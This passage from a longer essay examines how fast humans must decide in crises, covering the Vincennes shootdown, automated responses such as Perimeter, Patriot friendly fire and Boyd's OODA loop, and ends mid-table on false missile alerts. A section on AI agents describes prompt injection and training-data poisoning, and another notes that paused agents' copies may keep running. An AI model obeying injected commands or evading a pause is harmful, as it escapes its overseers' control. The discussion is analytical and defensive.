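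The ship's captain, Will Rogers, did not need permission to defend it. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, and the navy had then revised its rules to make clear that captains in the Persian Gulf did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what followed, largely from the ship's data tapes. Times are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

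| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Flight 655 takes off and the ship's radar detects it |
| 06:49 to 06:50 | about 40 | The crew begins radio warnings, first on the military distress frequency and then on the civilian one |
| 06:50 | | Several of the crew hear a report of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Rogers tells his superior he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; the superior agrees but wants a warning first |
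| 06:52 | 20 | Rogers holds his fire while the aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 | Another American warship, USS Sides, sends the last warning; Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 | Two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. A president has roughly twice as long, counting from the start of the briefing. The response on the Vincennes, from the first radar contact to the missiles, took seven minutes, compared with 21 for a nuclear launch. It was quicker mainly because the radar, the captain and the missiles were on one ship, so nobody had to be located and connected by telephone. The question Rogers faced was also much narrower because it concerned only one aircraft.

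Rogers was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that equipment fell in the control room.

The crew made two separate mistakes about the aircraft. The first was to attribute a military transponder code to it. A transponder answers radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 sent a civilian one throughout. An operator on Vincennes selected the airliner on his screen at take-off, but his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had moved away. The code he received matched one that intelligence reports associated with Iranian F-14s. Bandar Abbas was a military airfield as well as a civilian one, and investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

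The second mistake came in the last half-minute or so, when a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show that it climbed throughout. He may have read out the distance, which was falling, as the altitude. Navy medical officers advising the investigation suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who has already accepted an explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

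Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers to track many targets and guide missiles. The ship's computers had the right information throughout, and the investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the errors mattered less than this conclusion suggests. Aegis could track an aircraft but could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and without the F-14 report the contact would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe was defending his officers, but the label supports his point because it determined in advance how the crew would treat an aircraft they knew almost nothing about.

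Rogers had also said in advance that he would fire at 20 miles. The aircraft reached that distance without turning away, but he waited. A machine following his rule would have fired at least a minute earlier. The extra minute could have saved the airliner, but during it Rogers received a false report that the aircraft was descending. According to *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an account on the Iran Chamber Society's website about Iranian history, the crew of Sides had judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before Vincennes fired.

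Correcting the mistake took far longer than making it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving. Twenty-five days after the shooting, investigators reported that it had been climbing.

### How pre-set responses work

Rogers had authority in advance but still had to judge the case. A fully pre-set response removes that step too. Sandberg calls such responses "cached" actions, after the way computers store a result to avoid recalculating it. Many organisations already depend on pre-set responses.

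| Response | Trigger | Action | Time scale | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car airbag | Sensors register a crash | The bag inflates | Thousandths of a second | Engineers choose the threshold |
| Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch gun | Its radar tracks an object approaching like a missile | The gun fires | Seconds | The crew switches on the automatic mode and can stop it |
| Aegis in automatic mode | A target meets conditions that the crew has entered | The ship fires missiles | Seconds | The crew writes the conditions and can intervene |
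| Reactor shutdown | Power, pressure or another reading passes a set limit | Control rods enter the core | Seconds | Designers set the limits; operators look after cooling |
| Trading halt | A share or an index moves by a set percentage | The exchange suspends trading | Almost immediate | Regulators set the percentages; traders reassess |
| Japanese earthquake warning | Seismic sensors detect a large earthquake | Trains brake | Seconds | Railway staff decide when to restart |

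An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, according to Sandberg. No driver could decide that quickly. A ship's crew also has very little time to react to a low-flying missile. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, hardly enough for a sailor to report it and an officer to reply.

The Japanese trains combine early detection with a prepared action. An earthquake's most damaging waves move through rock at roughly three to four kilometres a second, while a radio signal arrives almost at once. If a sensor close to the source detects the earthquake, a train 100 kilometres away has around 25 to 30 seconds before the strong shaking, less the time the system needs to recognise the earthquake. The train can slow down in that time, though perhaps not stop. If a controller had to look at the data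 and telephone the driver, the warning would come too late to be useful.

Reactor designers use automation to give operators more time. When they analyse a possible accident, they commonly assume that the operators do nothing useful for a set period after it begins, so the automatic systems must keep the plant safe until that period ends. Its length depends on the country and the type of accident. In nuclear launch planning, by contrast, the president gets whatever time is left.

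Stock exchanges also use trading halts to give people time to think. American exchanges pause trading when a broad share index falls steeply enough, and regulators added limits for individual shares after the flash crash of 2010. Nobody needs to know why prices are falling for a halt to begin, and people can look for the cause during the pause.

Deciding in advance can help enormously when a failure doubles in size at a steady rate. Even the Slammer worm, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, would grow by only about 8% after detection if a cut-off stopped it one second later. The cut-off still has to detect the worm, and somebody has to have installed it on the right network.

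Deciding in advance does not make deliberation faster. Engineers and regulators may argue for years over a threshold that a machine then applies in a second. Sandberg expects automation of government to work best for routine, well-specified decisions that need no social or strategic intelligence. He also notes that large organisations have long combined slow and fast layers. An empire can respond sooner to a revolt by letting provincial governors put it down without waiting for the capital, but its rulers have to trust those governors.

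### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system for pre-set nuclear retaliation, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, said it lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

If the sensors registered an explosion, the system tested its communications with the General Staff. If the connection worked, somebody was probably still alive to give orders, and Perimeter would shut down after perhaps 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack. If the connection was dead, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could fire special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they crossed the country.

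On this account, Perimeter still needs a leader to activate it and officers in the bunker to launch. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, likewise call it semi-autonomous and describe it as a way of handing authority to a lower-level official.

Former Soviet officials have disagreed about how much of this existed. In interviews in the early 1990s, one general said the system would launch every missile automatically once someone activated it. Another said the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. A Central Committee adviser insisted that Dead Hand was operational by the early 1980s, but a missile designer said the automatic version never got past the design stage. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was working. It is not publicly known how much of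 it is automatic today.

If Yarynich was right, Perimeter, the best-known case of automation in nuclear command, used a decision made in advance to give leaders more time to judge. A Soviet leader who doubted an alarm could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the next warhead hit the Kremlin. The "preliminary command" in Khromov's notes served a similar purpose. Perimeter's trigger was an explosion, so it was no use for launching quickly and could do nothing during the half hour in which an American president would have to decide.

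*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) expects other states to find such systems attractive if they fear losing the ability to retaliate. Automation could give their leaders more time in a crisis, but these states are also the most likely to accept a system that might fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Perimeter as a reason to doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises to leave humans in control of launch.

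### Threats that nobody can take back

A government might also automate its response to make a threat more convincing. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would probably be suicidal, so the other side may assume that a leader will back down. A leader who hands the decision to a computer cannot back down as easily. The standard comparison is a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window.

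Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version he keeps the final decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

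The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to one version or the other. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20% compared with 10.9%). Even so, 42% to 47% of respondents supported military action, depending on the version.

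The wording may have helped produce these results, because the automated version included a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence, and its counterpart in the other version, when they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants again found the automated threat more believable and were less willing to defy it, but this time the difference in willingness was not statistically significant.

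In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, but the MPs did not find that threat more credible. They put the chance of nuclear use at around 39% in both cases. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation has been tested.

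Schwartz and Horowitz's commentary *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) summarizes the research as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility fits the public samples but not the MPs, who are closer to the people who would decide. Respondents were also all told that the system was switched on, which removed the largest practical doubt. In a real crisis, a government would have to work out whether the other side was bluffing, and a secret system would not frighten anybody.

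The side making the threat benefits from giving up the chance to reconsider, but this also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Respondents in the public samples recognized this danger, and in the first experiment they estimated the risk of an accidental nuclear launch to be more than 13 percentage points higher when the system was automatic. The MPs' estimates did not differ significantly.

### Choosing the trigger

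A response decided in advance works only if its trigger is well chosen. Sandberg argues that the condition should be both necessary and sufficient for action. A condition that is not sufficient will sometimes be met when nothing is wrong, and one that is not necessary can go unmet in a real emergency. The measurement must also be reliable, or the system will react to something other than the condition. He notes that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier, because trading had become too fast for anyone to check the signal first.

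The inquiry into Flight 655 shows how hard it is to find a good condition. US Department of Defense investigators proposed that American ships presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was assigned an altitude of 14,000 feet, so it would have failed this test too. The investigators therefore also wanted airliners to climb above 25,000 feet before they left the coast. The rule could work only if harmless aircraft changed their behaviour to fit it, and an attacker could do the same.

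The same problem arose with the American army's Patriot missile batteries during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot is a highly automated air-defence system that classifies approaching objects by how they fly. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission, killing its two crew. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that, according to the British inquiry, the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without the crew noticing.

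The operators had about a minute to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They were newly trained, and their battery lacked its normal links to other units because parts of their communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf. FlightGlobal adds that they fired at a range of 25 kilometres, in what an American report called "perceived self-defence". The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. It thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the operators had held their fire until the aircraft changed course.

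In April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F-18 and killed the pilot. An American fighter also bombed a Patriot radar that had wrongly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The same batteries appear to have intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The US Army Research Laboratory says 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements.

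The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, investigated Patriot's performance and concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had more say in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel also found that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

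The Vincennes and Tornado shootings make it hard to draw a general rule about people and machines. The Vincennes crew misread correct data from their computer, while the crew in Kuwait believed a computer that was wrong. More automation might have prevented the first shooting, and more independent human judgement the second, but both crews had very little time to find out whether their computer was right.

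Patriot's designers at least knew that friendly aircraft would be in the sky. A failure that nobody has imagined is worse, because nobody can write a rule for it in advance. Horowitz and colleagues point out that systems built from fixed rules often do badly in new situations. Sandberg makes the same criticism of trading halts, which stop the events their designers described but may let anything else through and give people a false sense of security. An AI company might set its systems to cut off any agent that sends out unusual amounts of data, but this would not stop an agent that caused harm through ordinary-looking requests.

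A response can also work as planned and still be inadequate. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power needed to cool them. Three cores melted, and the operators had to improvise for days.

### When false alarms are cheap

Defenders of pre-set responses can accept many of these errors if the response does little damage. A train that brakes for an earthquake that never comes is only delayed. An exchange can reopen after a false alarm, and an engineer can restart an AI agent after a mistaken pause. The trigger can then be sensitive and need not describe the danger precisely. A rule that pauses every agent whose behaviour differs from its usual pattern might catch a failure that nobody foresaw.

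A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the extra loss from failing to act on a real one. Acting is better on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed failure does a thousand times as much harm as a needless pause, it makes sense to pause whenever the probability of failure exceeds about 0.1%. The operators could accept almost a thousand false alarms for every real one.

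For launch on warning, by contrast, *F* is larger than *M*. *F* is enormous because acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. *M* is smaller than it looks, because launching would not stop the incoming warheads. It would mainly save the silo missiles, and the submarines could retaliate without them. If *F* were a hundred times *M*, a president should launch only when at least 99% sure. Someone who believed that the silo missiles were essential to deterrence would put *M* higher, but would still have to weigh it against the harm of starting a war by mistake.

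Pausing an AI system that helps to run a hospital or a power grid could kill people, and an attacker who learned what triggers the pause could set it off on purpose. Staff who have sat through hundreds of false alarms may switch the trigger off. The command to pause also has to reach the failing system, and pausing that system does not stop copies already running on other people's computers.

Still, operators can often make a pause less disruptive by keeping backups and practising restarts. Nobody can call back a missile, however well they prepare. Waiting is also dangerous, because a real attack would destroy the silos while the president waited. The nearest equivalents to a reversible pause are steps short of firing, such as sending up bombers with orders to turn back unless they receive a further command. Even these carry some risk, because an adversary who sees the bombers take off cannot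 be sure they will turn back.

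## The view that speed is the wrong measure, and what Boyd's loop says

The arguments so far assume that reaction time is what matters and differ over how far people can shorten it. Some military writers reject that assumption. They argue that people lose control mainly because they misunderstand what is happening, and that acting sooner on a misunderstanding only causes the damage sooner. Many of them draw on John Boyd, although his OODA loop is best known as an argument for speed.

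### From dogfights to a general theory

Boyd (1927–1997) taught air combat at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. His admirers say he had a standing bet that he could beat any pilot in a mock dogfight within 40 seconds, and that he never lost it. His manual *Aerial Attack Study* (1964) describes air combat manoeuvres and how to counter them. He drafted much of it off duty in late 1959 and early 1960, without a budget, and copied it on a mimeograph machine.

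In the 1960s he and the mathematician Thomas Christie worked out how to compare aircraft by their energy. Height and speed are both stores of energy, and a pilot can trade one for the other. What matters in a fight is how quickly the aircraft can add to the total:

specific excess power = (thrust − drag) × speed / weight.

A pilot with more of it at a given height, speed and rate of turn can climb or accelerate while the opponent cannot.

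By the mid-1970s Boyd thought this was only part of the answer. In the Korean War the Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster and fly higher than the American F-86 Sabre, yet the Sabre did far better in combat than this comparison suggested. The Americans claimed about ten victories for each loss. Later research has lowered that ratio considerably, and better training explains part of the remaining advantage. Boyd also credited the Sabre's hydraulic controls, which let its pilot switch manoeuvres more quickly.

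Boyd called such switches "fast transients" in a briefing of August 1976. *Fast transients?* (2010), a post on a website devoted to his ideas, explains that designers had concentrated on gaining energy until about the late 1960s, but Boyd wanted an aircraft that could also lose it quickly. On the briefing's next chart, he began to apply the idea to conflict in general.

Boyd finished "Destruction and Creation", a short essay about how people form ideas, that same year. He argued that people understand the world through mental models, and that every model eventually stops fitting. Someone who only refines a model from the inside makes the mismatch worse. The remedy is to break several models into parts and build a new one from some of the pieces. He later illustrated this with a snowmobile, which an inventor could imagine by combining skis, a boat's outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and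 the tracks of a toy tank. Boyd supported the argument with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. Those results concern formal systems and physics, so they can only serve as analogies for how a general thinks.

The essay does not mention the loop, as a reader points out in a comment under *Bookends* (2016), another post on the same site. The reader adds that in a 1977 interview Boyd spoke of getting inside an opponent's ability to "observe, decide, and act". Orientation was added to the list over the next few years.

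After retiring from the air force in 1975, Boyd presented the loop publicly in a slide briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", according to *Colonel John Boyd's "Patterns of Conflict" Online* by POGO, an American watchdog group. In the version usually cited, from 1986, he advised commanders to operate at a faster tempo than their adversaries or, better, to get inside their adversaries' loop, so that the other side faced ambiguous threats and became confused. He gave more than 1,500 briefings and often reworded them afterwards, as his biographer Grant Hammond recalls in the foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025). Readers can therefore find support in Boyd for more than one theory.

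### The whole loop

Most textbooks show the loop as four boxes in a circle. Boyd did not draw it in full until 1995, in a briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing", and his version has many more arrows.

| Part | What it contains | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Unfolding events, outside information and the results of one's own actions | To orientation |
| Orientation | Culture, genetic heritage, experience, new information, and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them | To decision, and also straight to observation and to action |
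| Decision | A choice, which Boyd labelled a hypothesis | To action, with feedback to observation |
| Action | Carrying out the choice, which Boyd labelled a test | To the outside world, whose response returns to observation |

Boyd called the two direct arrows out of orientation "implicit guidance and control". One goes to observation, because people's beliefs guide where they look and what they notice. The other goes to action, bypassing the decision. An experienced pilot who sees an opponent's wing drop will roll to follow before he can say why. Boyd wanted well-practised groups to work like this as much as possible and to save explicit decisions for cases that their shared understanding did not cover.

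The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar when he studied fire commanders in the 1980s. They rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one response, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would fail, and gave the order. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. In his best-known case, a lieutenant sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not react as he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing what was wrong, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed into a burning basement. He could react in moments because he knew from years of experience how such a fire should behave.

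Experience can also mislead. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes held his fire for an extra minute and got another observation, but the crew's belief that a fighter was approaching had probably already distorted it.

### One dogfight, two readings

Close readers of Boyd, such as Frans Osinga, a former Dutch F-16 pilot who wrote his doctorate on him, put orientation first. They argue that speed helps only when the person deciding understands the situation correctly. The popular reading is that the faster side wins. INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, calls the slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification. Tremblay, a US Marine Corps major, likewise complains in the thesis *Shaping and Adapting* of a misunderstanding that has crept in over time.

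A duel with invented timings shows the difference. Suppose a MiG is behind a Sabre. The Sabre pilot switches between hard left and hard right turns every two seconds, while the MiG pilot needs three seconds to see and match each turn. He matches the first turn at three seconds, when the Sabre is already a second into its next one. He matches the second at six seconds, just as the Sabre starts its fourth. He falls further behind until he overshoots and ends up in front of the Sabre's guns. On the popular reading, this happens only because the Sabre pilot changes direction faster than the MiG pilot can respond.

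But this assumes that the MiG pilot responds to every turn in order. An experienced pilot would see why the Sabre was weaving. The Sabre loses speed in each hard turn and the MiG climbs better, so the MiG pilot could stop following, pull up and dive on a slower target. He would have made one decision while the Sabre pilot made several, but he would have the advantage because he understood the fight better.

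The Sabre pilot's quick reversals keep his eyes on the first MiG and use up the speed he needs to escape. If there is a second MiG he has not noticed, faster reversals make him an easy target for it sooner.

The close readers have the better case on the 1995 drawing, but the popular reading has a basis in Boyd's advice about tempo. Richards (2018) quotes a definition that partly reconciles the two readings, in which being inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend it. By that standard, a commander could win with one surprising move followed by a long pause, and many quick moves could fail if the enemy expected them.

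### More attempts or better attempts

Speed and understanding contribute to success in different ways, and a simple formula separates them. Let *W* be the time before it is too late, *c* the time that one pass through the loop takes, and *p* the chance that a pass produces the right move. If wrong moves are survivable and each pass is a fresh attempt, the chance of finding the right move in time is

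1 − (1 − *p*)^(*W*/*c*),

where *W*/*c* is the number of complete passes. The table gives the result for a person with a fair picture of the situation (*p* = 30%) and for one whose picture is badly wrong (*p* = 2%). Both values are invented.

| | 1 pass | 6 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair picture | 30% | 88% | 99% |
| Badly wrong picture | 2% | 11% | 22% |

A confused pilot who doubles his speed from six passes to twelve raises his chance from 11% to 22%. If he instead corrected his picture of the fight and stayed at six passes, his chance would be 88%. The 22% is an overestimate, because someone who has misread a fight tends to repeat the same mistake, so his attempts are not fully independent.

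Speed still helps anyone who can survive errors and learn from them. The cases in the first column, though, allow only one attempt, and a person who finishes it early gains nothing.

### Why the loop has no clock

Boyd's loop does not measure how many seconds or minutes a person needs to react. Even the popular reading only compares the speeds of two opponents, so a pilot who takes three seconds loses to one who takes two and beats one who takes four.

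The fuller reading makes a time limit still harder to define, because the loop has no clear beginning. Much of the work behind a two-second turn happened in training years earlier. The parts also run at the same time, so their durations can't simply be added together. The British military analyst Jim Storr pointed out that, by the usual planning times, an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so its loop should take at least 36 hours. In the Gulf War, divisions reacted far faster, because they kept observing, orienting and acting and made decisions only occasionally. Storr concluded that there was no OODA loop. His figures are strong evidence against the four-step circle but much weaker evidence against the 1995 drawing.

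The 21 minutes of the American launch response are likewise the total for the steps of one procedure, and even those steps overlap, because the sensors keep observing while the president deliberates.

### Where one action ends the game

Boyd's loop fits nuclear command well up to the moment of decision. A president can read a satellite report, doubt it, ask a question and revise the assessment when the radar data arrive. The loop no longer fits after a launch. Boyd labelled action a test because its results come back as new observations and the person can then try something else, but a president who has launched on a false alarm has no chance to try something else.

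In the formula, the president has one pass, and only *p* matters. The minutes in the decision window help only if they raise *p*, for example by giving a second kind of sensor time to report. On this view, the time a leader takes is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. A frightened president could spend all seven minutes confirming a mistaken belief, while a well-prepared person can doubt an alarm quickly, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

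Boyd's advice about opponents also becomes dangerous in a nuclear crisis. He wanted to push an enemy from uncertainty and doubt through confusion and fear to panic and chaos, as Raska (2025) describes in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. An infantry commander in that condition may surrender, but a leader with nuclear weapons may conclude that an attack is coming and fire first, so each side has a strong interest in the other understanding what is going on.

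### Critics of the loop above the tactical level

Some scholars think Boyd's loop should apply only to air combat. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, summarises their case in an article for CSIS, a think tank in Washington. These scholars find the loop too simple and too abstract, and see little use for it in managing nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies.

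Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that Boyd's loop works even for larger battles. Boyd's model assumed two pilots in much the same position, whereas an army consists of many people who work at different paces and depend on one another's information. Its enemy may also know different things and reason differently, so "outpacing" that enemy's loop may mean little. Daniels adds that a force can run through its own loop so quickly that it loses track of what the enemy is doing. It might do better to wait until its advantage is greatest.

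Johnson replies that the critics overlook orientation and mistake the loop for a complete theory of how to win wars. Boyd meant the loop as one part of a larger body of work on how people and organisations adapt to uncertainty. Johnson also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who considered the loop a grand theory because it was simple and applied so widely. Gray's view is hard to reconcile with Johnson's argument that the loop is only part of a theory.

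The emphasis on orientation also makes Boyd's theory harder to test. If orientation includes culture, genes, experience and every new piece of information, an analyst can explain any defeat afterwards by saying that the loser was badly oriented. The popular reading, which emphasizes speed, is cruder, but researchers could test it with a stopwatch. To test the claim about orientation, they would have to measure how well each side understood the situation before they knew who had won. Psychologists who study pilots sometimes freeze a flight simulator and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are, and military staffs could do the same in a war game. Until somebody does so on a large scale, the claim that orientation matters more than speed rests mainly on examples.

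### When machines observe and orient

AI has revived interest in the loop because software can do each step faster than people can. Daniels warned in 2021 that this would lead armed forces to value speed over the quality of decisions. He cited a 2020 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which faster machine decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals of restraint. His distinction between a quick decision and a well-timed one still holds, although some of his technical complaints, such as the narrow limits of image recognition, are now dated.

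Raska describes a possible future in which machines carry out most of the loop in milliseconds and people only set the mission and supervise. He calls this idea largely theoretical. He worries mainly about orientation, because algorithms that learned from past data may work well in controlled conditions but fail when an enemy does something new or feeds them false information. Their operators would then face a "digital fog of war", unable to check a machine's sources or reasoning in time. An expert Raska interviewed described a related problem that exists even with people in charge. Forces point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and they analyse what they already believe they need to know. If a wrong picture determines what data they collect, collecting more will not correct it.

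Raska also describes an alternative that Thomas Greenwood and Frank Hoffman proposed in the *Marine Corps Gazette* in 2025. It has four stages: discovery, design, decision, and a last stage in which commanders communicate the decision and monitor the results. Discovery includes deliberately trying to understand your own side as well as the adversary, and design means continually asking whether you are working on the right problem. This model suits strategy better than one based on a dogfight, but it isn't useful to someone who has only ten seconds to decide.

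#### Observations from an adversary

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, see a more basic problem for AI agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. An agent may read web pages, query databases and run code, so much of what it observes is text written by strangers. The model receives this text in the same form as its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page, which security researchers call prompt injection. An attacker can also corrupt the training data, changing an agent's orientation months before anyone uses it.

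A fighter pilot had to outmanoeuvre an opponent to get inside the opponent's loop, but an attacker who supplies an agent's observations is inside from the start. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that the agent's speed is then irrelevant or even a weakness, because a faster loop leaves less time for checking. They propose that a builder can have any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. They give no measurements for this rule of thumb, and one reader of the essay objected that hospitals and shops already run reliably with unreliable people. Still, the essay identifies a case in which reaction time gives an operator almost no useful information, because someone who relies on a deceived agent's reports may respond promptly to events that never happened.

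#### From a loop to "predict-act"

White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, thinks that armed forces are replacing the loop without noticing. He describes three stages. In the first, machines combine observing and orienting into recognition, as when an F-35's computers merge data from several sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. In the second, they anticipate what an enemy will do. In the third, "predict-act", a system makes a forecast and acts on it once its confidence passes a threshold that a person set beforehand. Automatic ship defences already work this way for a few seconds at a time.

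White fears that such systems could start a flash war between nuclear powers, because they can predict an event without identifying why it might happen. He wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and to accept less certainty in last-second defence. He also wants restraint to be the default when a system's confidence is low, and staff to reconstruct a machine's plan by hand from time to time so that they stay able to question it.

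A reader commenting under White's article objects that White treats orientation as a mere step that a machine can merge with observation. The reader argues that the picture on the pilot's visor is only better observation, selected by an algorithm. Orientation determines which predictions seem plausible and which oddities count as warnings, so merging the two steps may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up. The reader makes a similar complaint about White's use of Klein's research. The experts Klein studied recognise patterns, but they also notice what is missing, imagine how a plan could fail and work out what caused what they see. A program that correctly classified the flames in the lieutenant's kitchen would still not have got his crew out.

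The objection also shows a problem with White's thresholds, because a confidence score depends on the data behind it. The comment calls such scores "calcified history". Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and mistakes 1% of harmless events for attacks. In exercises where half of all events are attacks, 99% of its alarms are genuine. In a tense peacetime where one event in a thousand is an attack, only about 9% are genuine. A commander who required 99% confidence, and who trusted a score based on the exercises, would then get about ten false alarms for every genuine one.

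#### A person above the cycle

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, propose moving humans above the cycle to supervise it. Machines would observe, orient and carry out actions continuously, within limits that people set and can change. A person would still decide whether to use force, because Murray and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give up accountability for speed.

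This would give the decision-maker a more current picture. If a system samples its surroundings every second, someone who deliberates for five minutes can draw on 300 updates instead of one early snapshot. But the deliberation would still take five minutes, and the person would be judging a situation that machines had already interpreted. The arrangement helps most when people lose time gathering information, and much less when they have the information but disagree about what it means.

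### The reply from speed

Writers who stress speed can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a correct understanding is useless if it comes after the damage is done. Murray and colleagues make this point themselves in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (2026). A commander who decides quickly from a single snapshot risks acting on a situation that has already changed, but one who slows down to keep up with the changes may miss the chance to act.

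In the formula, if one pass takes longer than the time available, the number of complete passes is zero, and so is the chance of success, however good the picture of events. If a worm spread as fast as Slammer, an engineer who needed ten minutes to understand it would finish after the network was already lost, even if the diagnosis was perfect. Boyd's advice to disorient an opponent would not help either, because it assumes the opponent has an understanding of events to disrupt, and a simple program that copies itself has none.

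Boyd's followers partly answer this by saying that people can do much of their orienting beforehand. The fire lieutenant did not need to study the building because he already had the understanding he needed, and implicit guidance and control let him act on it at once. An operations team that has often rehearsed shutting down its systems might recognise in seconds a failure that would take other people an hour to interpret. The advantage shrinks as the failure becomes less like anything the team has seen, although good preparation can still teach people to notice that something does not fit.

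When the team cannot tell what is wrong, a reversible step such as disconnecting a suspicious server lengthens *W* and is also a test in Boyd's sense. If the trouble continues elsewhere, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and the team may still have time to try again.

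## Whether people judged well in minutes: the false alarms

No leader has had to decide whether to retaliate during a real nuclear attack, so the only evidence of how well people judge a missile warning in minutes comes from false alarms. Some sent bomber crews running to their aircraft or woke White House officials, but none led to a launch. How reassuring that is depends on who made the judgement, how hard it was, and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

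### How many warnings there were

In June 1980, American command posts received false reports of Soviet attacks on two days in one week, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of telephone conference that officers used to assess a warning.

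A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If the commander of NORAD saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

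| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
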